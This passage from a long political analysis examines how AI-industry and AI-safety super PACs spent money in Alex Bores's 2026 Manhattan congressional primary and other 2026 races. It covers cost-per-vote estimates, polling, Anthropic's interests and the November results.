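Other supporters gave directly to Bores's campaign, which could accept up to $3,500 from each person for the primary. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* argued that such donations deserved more attention, because a campaign controls how it spends them. But few of Bores's donors lived in the district he was running to represent. In February, City & State's *Only 12% of Alex Bores’ donations come from NY-12* (2026) found that he had raised more in Berkeley, California, where several AI safety organisations are based, than in Manhattan. Candidates in prominent races often raise money nationally, but his main rivals raised a much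 larger share of their money in the district.

### Five votes for $3,500

Eric Neyman, who wrote the two LessWrong appeals for Bores in October 2025 and April 2026, tried to estimate what a donation would achieve. He multiplied the chance that it would change the election result by the good Bores might do in Congress, and compared the answer with what the money could achieve elsewhere.

In October he guessed that electing Bores would reduce existential risk by about one in 5,000. He thought Bores might direct public money to AI safety, improve bills and later hold higher office. By April he thought the benefits were even larger. Friends in Washington had told him that advisers were warning members of Congress against pro-safety positions because of Leading the Future, and he expected a Bores victory to make the super PAC less of a threat.

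In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Neyman estimated that another $3,500 would buy enough advertising and other outreach to gain about five votes, or $700 per vote. Five votes matter only in an extremely close race, so he also estimated the chance that Bores would narrowly lose without them. In October he had put the chance of a loss by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6 percent. By April he had raised it by a factor of about 1.5, to roughly 2.4 percent.

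If every losing margin below 1,000 votes is equally likely, one extra vote has a 0.0024 percent chance of deciding the race. Five extra votes have a 0.012 percent chance, or about one in 8,000. This matches Neyman's estimate that the donation would raise Bores's chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points. Raising his chance by a full percentage point would have cost about $300,000.

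| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bores's chance of winning | 20% | 30% |
| Votes gained from $3,500 | About 12 | About 5 |
| Cost per vote | About $300 | About $700 |
| Chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes | 1.6% | About 2.4% |
| Extra value from impressing possible endorsers | Large | Little |
| Gain in the chance of winning from $3,500 | Just over 0.04 points | Just over 0.01 points |

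The estimate of 0.04 points mentioned in the discussion of the April post applies to October. A donation was worth more then because campaigns that report strong early fundraising attract endorsements, and because there was less money in the race.

The estimates depend most on the assumed cost per vote, which has little evidence behind it. Neyman started from $100, a rule of thumb among people who work on campaigns, and tripled it for New York. He raised it again in April because so much other money had come in. He had warned readers in October not to trust the numbers very much. The experiments that Kalla and Broockman pooled suggest that persuasion can work in primaries, but they don't show what a vote costs on the Upper East Side. If a vote actually cost $2,000, the April estimate would fall by about two thirds.

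The value of a donation also depended on how much others spent later. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent most of its money in June, after Neyman's post, so by his reasoning about diminishing returns, the $3,500 probably bought fewer than five votes. Later spending had less effect on the value of volunteering. Neyman guessed that five to ten hours of canvassing or phone calls would gain a vote, and that about an hour might be enough for someone talking to people they already knew.

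The estimate of one in 5,000 for existential risk can't be tested. Someone who thinks one House member has almost no influence on AI policy would calculate a far lower value for the donation from the same number of votes.

Neyman also thought that Leading the Future's attacks had raised Bores's chances, though the network could still take credit for his likely defeat. He argued for donating partly because he expected legislators to draw very different lessons from a win by 1 percent and a loss by 1 percent, though he acknowledged that they would be wrong to do so.

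A commenter on the April post proposed that Coefficient Giving's political arm donate $1 million, partly to prove that AI safety advocates weren't working for the industry. After others pointed out that only a super PAC could accept that much, the commenter began to doubt the whole idea, because the donation might turn people who dislike the AI industry against Bores.

### How the ads presented Bores

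The ads supporting Bores were mostly about his enemies. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five commercials in one break during the June debate concerned him: Think Big's attack, the robotic-voice ad about "Trump's megadonors", and one that presented him as a champion of the working class. The Guardrails Alliance told viewers that "AI oligarchs" and a major Trump donor were trying to buy the seat, and asked them to "send them a message".

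None of these ads, as quoted by reporters, explained what the RAISE Act requires. Bores's allies presumably left this out for the same reason Think Big dropped the bill from most of its own messages. The pro-Bores ads were still more closely connected to AI policy than Think Big's, because the industry really was attacking him over an AI law.

Bores presented the race as a national test. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores (2026) described learning in November that an AI super PAC had made him its main enemy. According to the article's introduction, the result would show other politicians "whether AI can be checked at all". Presenting the race this way helped him raise money and attract attention, but it also made his defeat more useful to Leading the Future.

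### Anthropic's own interests

Several critics of the industry group Anthropic with its rivals. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) lists it with OpenAI, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz among a small group of companies and individuals that gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms. Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks tech money in politics, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

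Anthropic denied in its February statement that the policies were for its own benefit. It said effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency requirements should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, to avoid holding back smaller competitors.

How convincing this is depends on the policy. Export controls on chips slow down Anthropic's Chinese competitors. In July the company also called for action against "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another company's model without permission. Stopping these would protect Anthropic's products from cheap imitation. Both measures may make the world safer, but they also clearly benefit the company's business.

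In the same statement, Anthropic said governments should be able to fine developers and to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. These powers could badly hurt Anthropic's business, since it builds some of the most capable models. A company interested only in profit would have little reason to ask for them, although asking carried little risk while Congress was nowhere near passing such a law.

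Employees' motives are harder to separate from the company's. Many joined Anthropic because they worried about AI risk, and they might have supported Bores wherever they worked. Many also own shares in the company, so they stand to gain if regulation favours it. Whether these interests weaken the case for blaming the backlash on industry money is a separate question. Kovacevich argues that without Anthropic's support for state laws, the fight might never have happened.

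### The North Carolina primary

Some progressives saw Public First as an opponent. Nida Allam, a county commissioner, challenged Representative Valerie Foushee in the March 2026 Democratic primary for North Carolina's 4th congressional district. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1.6 million supporting Foushee, nearly all of it in the last ten days. Foushee won by about 1,200 votes, according to NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*.

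Allam supported a national moratorium on new data centres, but Foushee did not. A developer wanted to build a huge data centre near the town of Apex, and hundreds of residents had organised against it. Allam told a press conference that the industry had entered the race to clean up its image. She said of the super PAC's name, "They think we can't see right through it."

Foushee also had a role in writing her party's AI policy. In December, House Democrats had made her one of three co-chairs of a commission on AI, and Public First was also running ads for another co-chair, Gottheimer. Dayen (2026), in the American Prospect, saw at least the suggestion of a conflict of interest. Foushee's campaign did not answer his request for comment. Public First's mission is to help politicians who will work on AI safeguards, so supporting the people who draft them is consistent with its aims, but an ordinary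 industry lobby would behave the same way.

Andrabi (2026), in *AI Is the New AIPAC*, compared the AI super PACs to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobby that has spent heavily in Democratic primaries on ads that don't mention Israel. He wrote that none of the ads for Foushee mentioned AI. They praised her for opposing Trump and ICE, much as Think Big's January ad had used ICE against Bores. Andrabi is the communications director of Justice Democrats, which had endorsed Allam, and he wants to nationalise the AI industry. But his point about the ads is a fair objection to a group that claims to educate the public about AI.

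He also described Jobs and Democracy PAC as Anthropic's super PAC, but he was writing in March, before Anthropic disclosed the condition on its gift. If the nonprofit kept to that condition, the company's money didn't pay for Foushee's ads, and most of the donors who did pay remain unknown.

The spending could well have decided the race. At Neyman's April price of $700 a vote, $1.6 million would have moved about 2,300 votes, nearly twice Foushee's margin, and advertising is cheaper in North Carolina than in Manhattan. But Allam had a large lead in outside money before Public First arrived. A group founded to counter pro-Israel spending had spent about $600,000 to help Allam, and other progressive committees had added nearly $500,000.

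The dispute came from a difference over what regulating AI should mean. Public First wants companies to control the dangers of powerful models, and its published aims do not include stopping data centres. Allam's supporters were worried about electricity bills, water and the companies' power, so a politician could fully satisfy Public First and still disappoint them. This division caused Bores less trouble. By June, the Working Families Party and the teachers' union were helping to pay for the Guardrails Alliance's ads for him, which put them on the same side as Anthropic's employees.

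## The June 2026 primary and what the spending did

Micah Lasher won the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district on 23 June 2026. In the final count, he received 41,940 votes (38.9 percent) and Alex Bores received 37,637 (34.9 percent), a margin of 4,303 votes out of 107,890. Many news reports still use early counts of 39.1 and 35.0 percent. Jack Schlossberg came third with 10.9 percent. Nina Schwalbe, a health care activist, took 7.2 percent, and George Conway, a former Republican known for his attacks on Trump, took 6.1 percent. Three minor candidates shared most of the rest.

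The district runs from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per head in the country, according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station. Democrats there outnumber Republicans by more than six to one (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026, *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*), so the primary practically decided who would go to Congress.

Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. He had worked for retiring congressman Jerry Nadler, Governor Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and all three supported him. Nadler endorsed him on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)*. Bloomberg promised $5 million in the spring and eventually gave $10 million to a super PAC that backed Lasher. West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is “the Fight of Our Time”* (2026) reports that Bores had strong union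 support but most of the party establishment was on Lasher's side. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who lives in the district, stayed out of the race, though he endorsed candidates in three other House primaries in the city, all of whom won.

The result is also weak evidence of what voters thought about regulating AI. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on new data centres, and Schlossberg had called the act "watered down", according to Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground*. This may be why Leading the Future endorsed none of Bores's opponents. Bores and Lasher, who had both sponsored the law the network was campaigning against, together won nearly 74 percent of the vote. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI camps that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you".

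### How much the groups spent

Published totals for the race range from $15 million to $39 million, mainly because they count different groups.

Nearly all of the spending against Bores came from Think Big. The total was $8.15 million, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, which summarizes a Verge report based on FEC data. Bores said after the vote that the AI companies' side had spent more than $10 million. By his account, the network had threatened in December to spend that much, but it spent less.

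The groups supporting Bores spent $19.26 million. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $13.2 million of this. Most of the other $6 million presumably came from Chris Larsen's super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance and Dream NYC.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $8.15 million | Think Big's spending against Bores |
| About $13.2 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending for Bores |
| About $19.3 million | All AI-linked groups supporting Bores |
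| About $21.3 million | Think Big and Jobs and Democracy PAC together |
| About $27.4 million | All AI-linked groups on both sides |
| More than $39 million | All outside groups, including Bloomberg's $10 million |

The last total comes from Campbell and Wuthmann. Reports from just before the vote gave lower figures because much of the money arrived at the end. On 22 June, WYSU put the AI groups' spending at more than $15 million. By then, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous tracker of FEC filings, already listed $18.9 million for the two main networks. Jobs and Democracy PAC still had more than $2 million to report after that.

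"AI-linked" is a loose label for some of these groups. Larsen made his fortune in crypto, though Newsday notes that he is also an investor in Anthropic. Teachers' and professors' unions supported the Guardrails Alliance. Headlines about a war between OpenAI and Anthropic are even less accurate, because there is no public evidence that either company paid for the ads itself.

Dividing the money by the votes gives an idea of its scale:

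| Spending | Votes | Dollars per vote |
|---|---|---|
| $19.26 million for Bores | 37,637 for Bores | $512 |
| $10 million from Bloomberg for Lasher | 41,940 for Lasher | $238 |
| $8.15 million against Bores | 70,253 for anyone else | $116 |
| $27.41 million from both AI sides | 107,890 in total | $254 |

These averages exclude the candidates' own campaign spending. They also don't show what it cost to change a vote, since most of these voters would have made the same choice without seeing an ad. Conway's campaign had spent $5.7 million by 3 June, far more than any other candidate's, but he finished fifth with 6,588 votes, or about $870 per vote.

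### Whether the attacks cost Bores votes

The spending could have affected politics in several ways that people often conflate. The attack ads could have turned voters against Bores. The publicity and the money spent defending him could have won him voters. His defeat could also have frightened other legislators, even if the ads did not contribute to it.

The polls offer some evidence about the ads, but they are hard to compare. In late February, each super PAC network commissioned a poll and gave it to Transformer, which published both in *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Public First's poll had Bores in first place with 20 percent. Leading the Future's poll and one for Conway's campaign both had him at 11 percent, behind Schlossberg and Conway. The gap is too large for chance alone to explain, so the pollsters must have differed in whom they asked or how they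 asked. Each network also had a reason to release a poll that suited it.

The last poll in the table below covers only voters aged 50 and over. Siena College conducted it for AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, which published it in *2026 Midterm Election Poll* (2026).

| Date | Pollster | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–9 February | Schoen Cooperman | 9% | 8% | 23% | 33% |
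| 22–25 February | Schoen Cooperman (Leading the Future's poll) | 11% | 6% | 23% | 36% |
| 25 February–2 March | GQR (Conway's campaign) | 11% | 11% | 25% | 33% |
| 26–27 February | Public Policy Polling (Public First's poll) | 20% | 19% | 18% | 30% |
| 9–13 March | Hart Research | 19% | 14% | 22% | 31% |
| 16–22 April | Honan Strategy Group | 19% | 28% | 20% | 23% |
| 6–9 May | Hart Research | 21% | 20% | 17% | 28% |
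| 12–14 May | GQR | 26% | 23% | 14% | Not reported |
| 16–17 May | Emerson College | 20% | 22% | 11% | 32% |
| 27 May–1 June | Siena College for AARP (aged 50 and over) | 21% | 32% | 9% | 21% |
| 23 June | Result | 34.9% | 38.9% | 10.9% | |

The polls from February and early March vary too much to show a trend. From mid-March to the end of May, Bores stayed at around 20 percent, apart from one poll that had him at 26. Over that period, Think Big's spending against him roughly doubled, from about $2 million to $4 million, and his support didn't visibly fall. But Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending also rose, from about $500,000 to $3 million, so the effects of the two campaigns may have cancelled each other out.

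Most of the money came after the Emerson poll in mid-May. Think Big then spent nearly $5 million more, and the groups defending Bores spent well over $10 million. The poll showed Lasher two points ahead with a third of voters undecided, and he won by four. Between the poll and the vote, Bores gained 15 points and Lasher gained 17. Late deciders seem to have split almost evenly, which suggests that the last attacks didn't badly hurt Bores, or at least that his defenders made up for most of the damage.

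But even a small effect from the attacks could have decided the race. Each voter who switched from Bores to Lasher changed the margin by two votes, so 2,152 switches, or 2 percent of the people who voted, were enough to account for the whole margin. The Emerson poll had a margin of error of 4.8 points, and none of the other polls was precise enough to detect such a small effect either. The ads may therefore have decided the race without a measurable change in the polls. The same is true of Bloomberg's $10 million, Nadler's endorsement and many other factors.

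Research on campaigning is of limited help in estimating the effect of this spending. The field experiments that Kalla and Broockman pooled make some effect in a primary plausible, but few of them tested television ads, which Think Big bought heavily. Manhattan voters also saw ads from both sides in the same commercial breaks. And because the race had eight candidates, some of the votes that Think Big took from Bores may have gone to candidates other than Lasher.

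Neyman guessed in April that a vote for Bores cost about $700. If that price had held for all the money on both sides, Think Big would have taken about 11,600 votes from Bores and his defenders would have gained him about 27,500. He would then have finished with about 20 percent without any AI money. That seems too low, because he was already at 19 or 20 percent in two polls by mid-March, with about 30 percent of voters undecided and hardly any outside money behind him. The last several million dollars probably bought far fewer votes than the first.

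Lasher comfortably won the Upper West Side, his home, as expected. He also did surprisingly well on the Upper East Side, part of which Bores represented in the Assembly. Bores was strongest in younger areas such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards. This is roughly the pattern we'd expect if television attacks work best on older people, who watch more television, but also if older Democrats trusted Nadler and remembered Bloomberg fondly. AARP's poll already had Lasher well ahead among voters over 50 before Think Big made its largest purchases of airtime in June.

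### Whether the publicity helped him

Supporters of AI regulation argue that the attacks backfired. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that the backlash had lifted Bores from single digits in the polls "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat".

Neyman, writing in April, had originally expected Bores to say little about AI because voters didn't care much about it. After the network named him its first target, Bores made AI arguably his main issue and received national coverage that House candidates almost never get. The attack let him tell Manhattan Democrats, a receptive audience, that billionaires were trying to silence him. He said in his concession speech that he hadn't entered the race to make a point about AI, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

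Forecasts also moved in Bores's favour. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal on the EA Forum, reports that Neyman's estimate of his chance of winning had risen from 20 to 30 percent by April, and that prediction markets had reached 41 percent by June. These forecasts show that informed observers didn't think the attacks had ended his chances. They aren't independent evidence that the attacks backfired, because the forecasters were looking at the same polls as everyone else.

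Bores's support grew less than Lasher's, even though no AI super PAC had raised Lasher's profile. In Schoen Cooperman's early February poll, Bores had 9 percent and Lasher 8. By June, Bores had gained 26 points and Lasher 31. Both men benefited as undecided voters made up their minds, Schlossberg and Conway lost support, and other candidates withdrew, so some of Bores's rise would have happened without the super PAC spending.

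The timing also raises doubts about the backfire argument. By early February, Leading the Future had been attacking Bores for almost three months, with national press coverage from the start. If Leading the Future's poll from that time was right, the publicity had helped him very little. If Public First's poll a few weeks later was right, the publicity may have helped him a lot, but the poll for Conway's campaign agreed with Leading the Future's. The backfire argument therefore depends partly on which polls one trusts.

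The stronger argument that Leading the Future's attack backfired is that it drew money to its target. Jobs and Democracy PAC, Larsen and the Guardrails Alliance all entered the race after Leading the Future did. They would probably have spent something on the legislator who wrote the RAISE Act anyway. But Manny Rutinel, who wrote an AI bill in Colorado and was also running for Congress, had only about $1 million of AI super PAC money behind him a week before his primary, according to The Information. A campaign in Manhattan costs more than one in Colorado, but it is unlikely to cost nineteen times more. The attack probably prompted much of the $19 million.

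It is unclear whether the extra money helped Bores. It paid for a lot of advertising, but it also gave Lasher and Schlossberg a reason to call him the candidate of a rival AI company, which they did at the June debate. Moore (2026), in *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*, a report for NPR, likewise concluded that it was unclear whether the attention had brought Bores closer to victory or further from it.

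His defeat is also weak evidence on the question. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the attacks and defence together lowered Bores's chance of winning to 25 percent or raised it to 40 percent. A defeat would be 75 percent likely in the first case and 60 percent likely in the second, so learning that he lost should raise this person's confidence that the affair hurt him from 50 to about 56 percent. The narrow margin is slight evidence the other way. Learning more would require many races in which a super PAC attacked some sponsors of AI bills and left similar ones alone, and there was only one race like this. Kovacevich, of the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that no other contest in the country had so far drawn in both AI camps on opposite sides, and that he didn't expect another.

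### What each side made of the result

Leading the Future had spent seven months trying to beat Bores. When he lost, its election-night statement left out his name and referred to support for "strong and smart guardrails", according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Josh Vlasto used the same phrase to Axios when asked about the defeat.

This silence is odd for a group that wanted to make an example of someone, since a warning works only if people connect the defeat with the attack. Calvin took it as a sign that the network knew it hadn't caused the result. He may be right, but the network could have had other reasons to stay quiet. The seat had gone to another critic of the industry, whom the network would now have to deal with in Congress, and boasting about an $8 million victory would have confirmed what Bores had been telling voters about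 the network.

After his narrow defeat, Bores said that the example was "not the one the AI oligarchs intended" and that they had learned how ready people were to push back. A week before the vote, he had written in The Nation that if the ads could take him out, a chilling effect would reach every statehouse and congressional office, and that a victory would reverse it. The two statements can't both be right unless the narrowness of the defeat prevented the chilling effect, though a candidate shouldn't be held too strictly to what he writes to win votes or says to console his supporters.

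Brad Carson of Public First called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it had shown how much money supporters of AI safety could raise. He also told Politico that pressure from his super PACs had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. OpenAI declined to comment on the network, and it had other reasons to do so, including bad publicity and its changing position on regulation. Kovacevich was unimpressed by Carson's account, saying, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed."

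He told Rogelberg he didn't think Leading the Future had succeeded either, because it had failed to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat. Public First, he said, had failed to elect the champion it wanted to show off. The Information called the result a "Pyrrhic victory" for Leading the Future, saying the network had turned a quiet local race into national news and made voters think more about AI. NOTUS, however, counted the result among the network's first wins in a competitive election.

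The sharpest criticism came from the network's own side of the debate. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House who was about to join OpenAI, wrote on X that it wasn't crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores. He suggested that Lasher's moratorium on data centres could harm the industry more than anything Bores wanted. A safety plan costs a large developer about as much as a few employees, whereas a ban on new data centres would limit its computing power.

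Ball's argument is persuasive if the network wanted the best available member for one seat out of 435, but weaker if it wanted to influence other legislators. Supporting Bores would have shown state legislators that they could write an AI safety law against the industry's wishes and still get its help when they ran for Congress. Whether the network was wrong to oppose him depends mostly on whether doing so deterred others from writing such laws.

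### Whether other legislators were frightened

Before the vote, there were signs that the spending was working. In April, Neyman wrote that his friends in AI policy in Washington said it was. Bores wrote that Democratic leaders had told candidates in competitive seats to avoid talking about AI. But Bores was a candidate himself and Neyman wanted him to win, and neither named a politician who had given way. The leaders might also have given this advice for ordinary electoral reasons. AI ranked only 29th out of 39 issues in one large survey of voters, and a candidate in a close race usually does better to talk about prices.

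The clearest public counterexample is Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who sponsored an AI transparency bill that the White House pressed him to drop. He denounced AI super PACs and their donors in his campaign for the state Senate, won in the same week that Bores lost, and told Axios that he would keep working on AI in the Senate. But he is only one person, and the pressure Axios describes came from the White House, not from a multimillion-dollar ad campaign like the one Bores faced.

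Bores's opponents are a better test in one respect, because they saw the attacks up close. Neither Lasher nor Schlossberg moved towards the industry during the campaign. Lasher kept his support for a data centre moratorium, and Schlossberg complained that the RAISE Act was too weak. After winning, Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores, according to Rogelberg. But being tough on AI companies carried little risk in a Manhattan Democratic primary, and Think Big was targeting Bores rather than them. A Republican in Ohio or a Democrat in a swing seat might have judged the risk differently.

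Two months after Leading the Future named Bores as its target, the New York Senate passed Hochul's amendments by the same margin as the original bill. The matching margins are weak evidence that the network had not intimidated senators. The amendments weakened the law and Leading the Future accepted the result, so senators had no reason to fear the network when they voted for them.

Bills that legislators decided not to introduce would be better evidence. One could look for them by comparing how many AI safety bills were introduced before and after November 2025, both in the four states the network singled out at its launch and in similar states it hadn't mentioned. The comparison should focus on legislators who hoped to run for Congress, since they had the most to lose. Interviews can't replace it, because a legislator like Fiefia is happy to tell a reporter that he isn't afraid, but one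 who quietly dropped a bill has reason to give some other explanation.

Even a good comparison would have to account for other changes over the same period. When the network targeted Bores, the White House and the largest AI companies mostly agreed that the industry should have as few rules as possible. By June, Politico reports, the White House was taking more interest in regulating the most advanced models, and OpenAI was supporting stricter state safety measures and mandatory federal reviews. A legislator who sponsored an AI bill that summer may have acted out of courage or because the position had become safer.

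How much legislators fear the network also depends on what they expect it to do next. By late June it had been involved in nearly 30 races, almost always to support a candidate. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run another negative campaign like the one against Bores. Carson said he would welcome one, because the fight had made AI safety a more prominent issue. At the end of June, Leading the Future still had $31.5 million, according to Axios, enough for almost four more campaigns as large as the Bores one.

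## Other races and the November 2026 elections

Leading the Future doesn't appear to have run another campaign like the one against Bores. In most other races it spent a few hundred thousand dollars to support a candidate, often in a safe seat. It did badly in the few close November races it entered.

### Whom Leading the Future supported

Leading the Future kept to its plan of supporting both parties, and in May it endorsed three Democrats, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By 22 June the network had spent $23.5 million on dozens of races, from Georgia to Montana, WYSU reported. Roughly a third of that went to attacking Bores. The other $15 million or so was spread over nearly 30 races, an average of about half a million dollars each. Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, was a fairly typical case. American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad for him before the March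 primary, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and he won the nomination.

In a Newsweek analysis, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, Rouhandeh (2026) counted more than $29 million of direct spending by all pro-AI groups by late October. Most of it supported candidates rather than attacking them. The count seems to leave out the Manhattan primary, because it puts all supportive spending by AI-sceptic groups at $11 million, less than the $19 million that Bores's defenders alone had spent.

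Pro-AI groups spent about $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, although the White House had complained in 2025 that Leading the Future was helping Democrats. Newsweek also scored members of Congress from one (sceptic) to five (booster). On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, so the industry had more potential allies among Republicans. Ritchie Torres of New York, whose Bronx seat is one of the safest in the country, was the only Democrat to receive more than $1 million from pro-AI groups.

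### Other authors of AI laws

Two other legislators who wrote AI safety laws were also running for Congress. If Leading the Future had a general policy of punishing such legislators, it would likely have attacked them as well as Bores.

Manny Rutinel, who had written an AI bill in the Colorado legislature, won the Democratic nomination in Colorado's 8th district and then unseated the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, lists $977,000 from Chris Larsen's super PAC to help Rutinel in the primary and $600,000 from the Public First network against Evans. She lists no AI money on the other side.

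Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, was an even more obvious target than Bores. He entered the race for Nancy Pelosi's House seat in San Francisco in October 2025, a month before Leading the Future named Bores as a target, and California was one of the four states the network had singled out at its launch. There is no sign that the network attacked Wiener nearly as heavily as it did Bores. One possible reason is that it had accepted the final RAISE Act, most of which New York had copied from SB 53, so it would have struggled to justify attacking the author of the original law.

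Bores was therefore an exception, which weakens the deterrent effect that the campaign against him was probably meant to have. Legislators can see from New York that writing an AI bill could bring an $8 million attack, but also from Colorado that it could bring more than $1.5 million of help and a seat in Congress. Leading the Future may have thought one example was enough, or the large sums spent defending Bores may have discouraged it from trying again.

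### State races and Meta's super PACs

Meta set up its own super PACs. By June 2026 these included Forge the Future, for state races in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow, for those in Illinois, according to the anonymous tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Meta's committees had spent $1.9 million in total. Two others, American Tech Excellence and META California, held $45 million and $20 million but were dormant.

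Leading the Future's main state-level effort was in Florida, where the legislature and governor had been arguing over AI rules. The group transferred $3 million to American Mission Florida, the offshoot that backed Byron Donalds for governor, according to Tech Oversight (2026). That is more than pro-AI groups spent to support any candidate for Congress except a senator in South Carolina.

State races are a sensible place for this money because states have written nearly all American AI safety laws, and a state legislative seat costs far less to contest than one in Congress. Spending on state races is also harder to track. Committees that work only on state elections generally report to state agencies rather than the FEC, so the usual national totals leave much of it out. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026), an August article in the Arizona Capitol Times, reports that AI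 super PACs raised $107 million and spent $55.5 million, but the spending figure covers only federal races.

### Where the two networks spent

In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) sorted the federal spending of Leading the Future and Public First by type of race. His analysis for The Intercept combined the networks' FEC reports with independent ratings of how close each contest was likely to be. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million (42 percent) on Bores. By late October they had spent only $8.5 million on the general election, $7.4 million of it from Leading the Future, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026).

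Only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending, or roughly $3 million of about $59 million, went to general election races that either party might have won.

Sledge attributes the retreat largely to public opinion. In a Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres in their own community. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI systems that "no one asked for". Sledge also thinks the networks were buying "a few friends in Congress", who can be as useful for stopping a bill as for passing one.

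The second explanation doesn't require a backlash, because a group that wants allies in safe seats will spend most of its money on primaries. The 5 percent figure also understates the networks' interest in close seats, because some of their primary money helped choose the nominees for those seats. White records $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout, all in the primary for North Carolina's 1st district, which was one of the closest seats in the country in November.

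The better evidence for a retreat is that Leading the Future's super PACs still had $34 million a week before an election that would decide control of Congress. A group confident that its support helped candidates would presumably have spent more of that money.

### Ads that left out AI

Koltai's study for Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, covered more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates. The ads often didn't mention AI. Koltai found that Public First, like Leading the Future, varied its message by party. In Texas, Public First's Republican arm supported Carlos De La Cruz and its Democratic arm supported Colin Allred, with ads that took opposite sides on Trump.

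The study covers only online video, not what the networks said on television or in the mail, but the pattern probably holds more widely. The Texas Tribune found that American Mission's ad for Gober didn't explicitly mention AI. It came closest when it mentioned his support for investing in technology to "defeat China".

Super PACs on both sides had good reason to avoid mentioning AI in their ads. Leading the Future would have had to defend an unpopular industry. Public First had a more popular position, but most voters cared less about AI than about prices. As a result, hardly anyone who voted for these candidates did so because of their views on AI, although the candidates know who paid for the ads.

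The Manhattan primary was unusual in this respect too, because both sides there told voters about the AI companies' money.

### The results in November

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), published in Time, reports that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures that night, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

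Many reports of the results combine AI and crypto money, including White's total of $250 million, about $170 million of which came from crypto. She found that the side these industries backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning. The industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of the money on the losing side came from crypto groups, which had spent more than $64 million in Ohio against Sherrod Brown, who won his race to return to the Senate. AI super PACs spent about $79 million over the election cycle, and the most they spent on a close general election was less than a tenth of the most that crypto groups spent on one.

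The table shows only AI money and covers close races for which White or Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, gives an amount.

| Race | Group and what it wanted | Amount | Got the result it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | American Mission and Building the Future for Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | No |
| Montana 1st | American Mission for Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | No |
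| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | $509,000 | No |
| North Carolina 1st | Guardrails Alliance against Buckhout | $612,000 | Yes |
| Florida 25th | Think Big for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Yes |
| Florida 25th | Public First's Republican arm for Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | No |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First network for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | $960,000 | No |
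| Nebraska Senate | Public First's Republican arm for Pete Ricketts (R) | $274,000 | Yes |
| Colorado 8th | Public First network against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Yes |
| Colorado 8th | You Can Push Back for Manny Rutinel (D), in the primary | $977,000 | Yes |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future for Mike Rogers (R) | Just over $1 million | No |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins (R) | $810,000 | No |
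| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future for Ashley Hinson (R) | $171,000 | No |
| Kansas Senate | AI groups for Roger Marshall (R) | $81,000 | No |

White describes Alliance for a Better Future as a conservative AI group. Its ad in Kansas promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it for their own benefit.

The two networks opposed each other again in the Florida race, where Leading the Future supported the Democrat and Public First supported the Republican, so neither network was simply a proxy for a party. In June, Kovacevich had told Rogelberg that he didn't expect the networks to oppose each other again after the Manhattan race.

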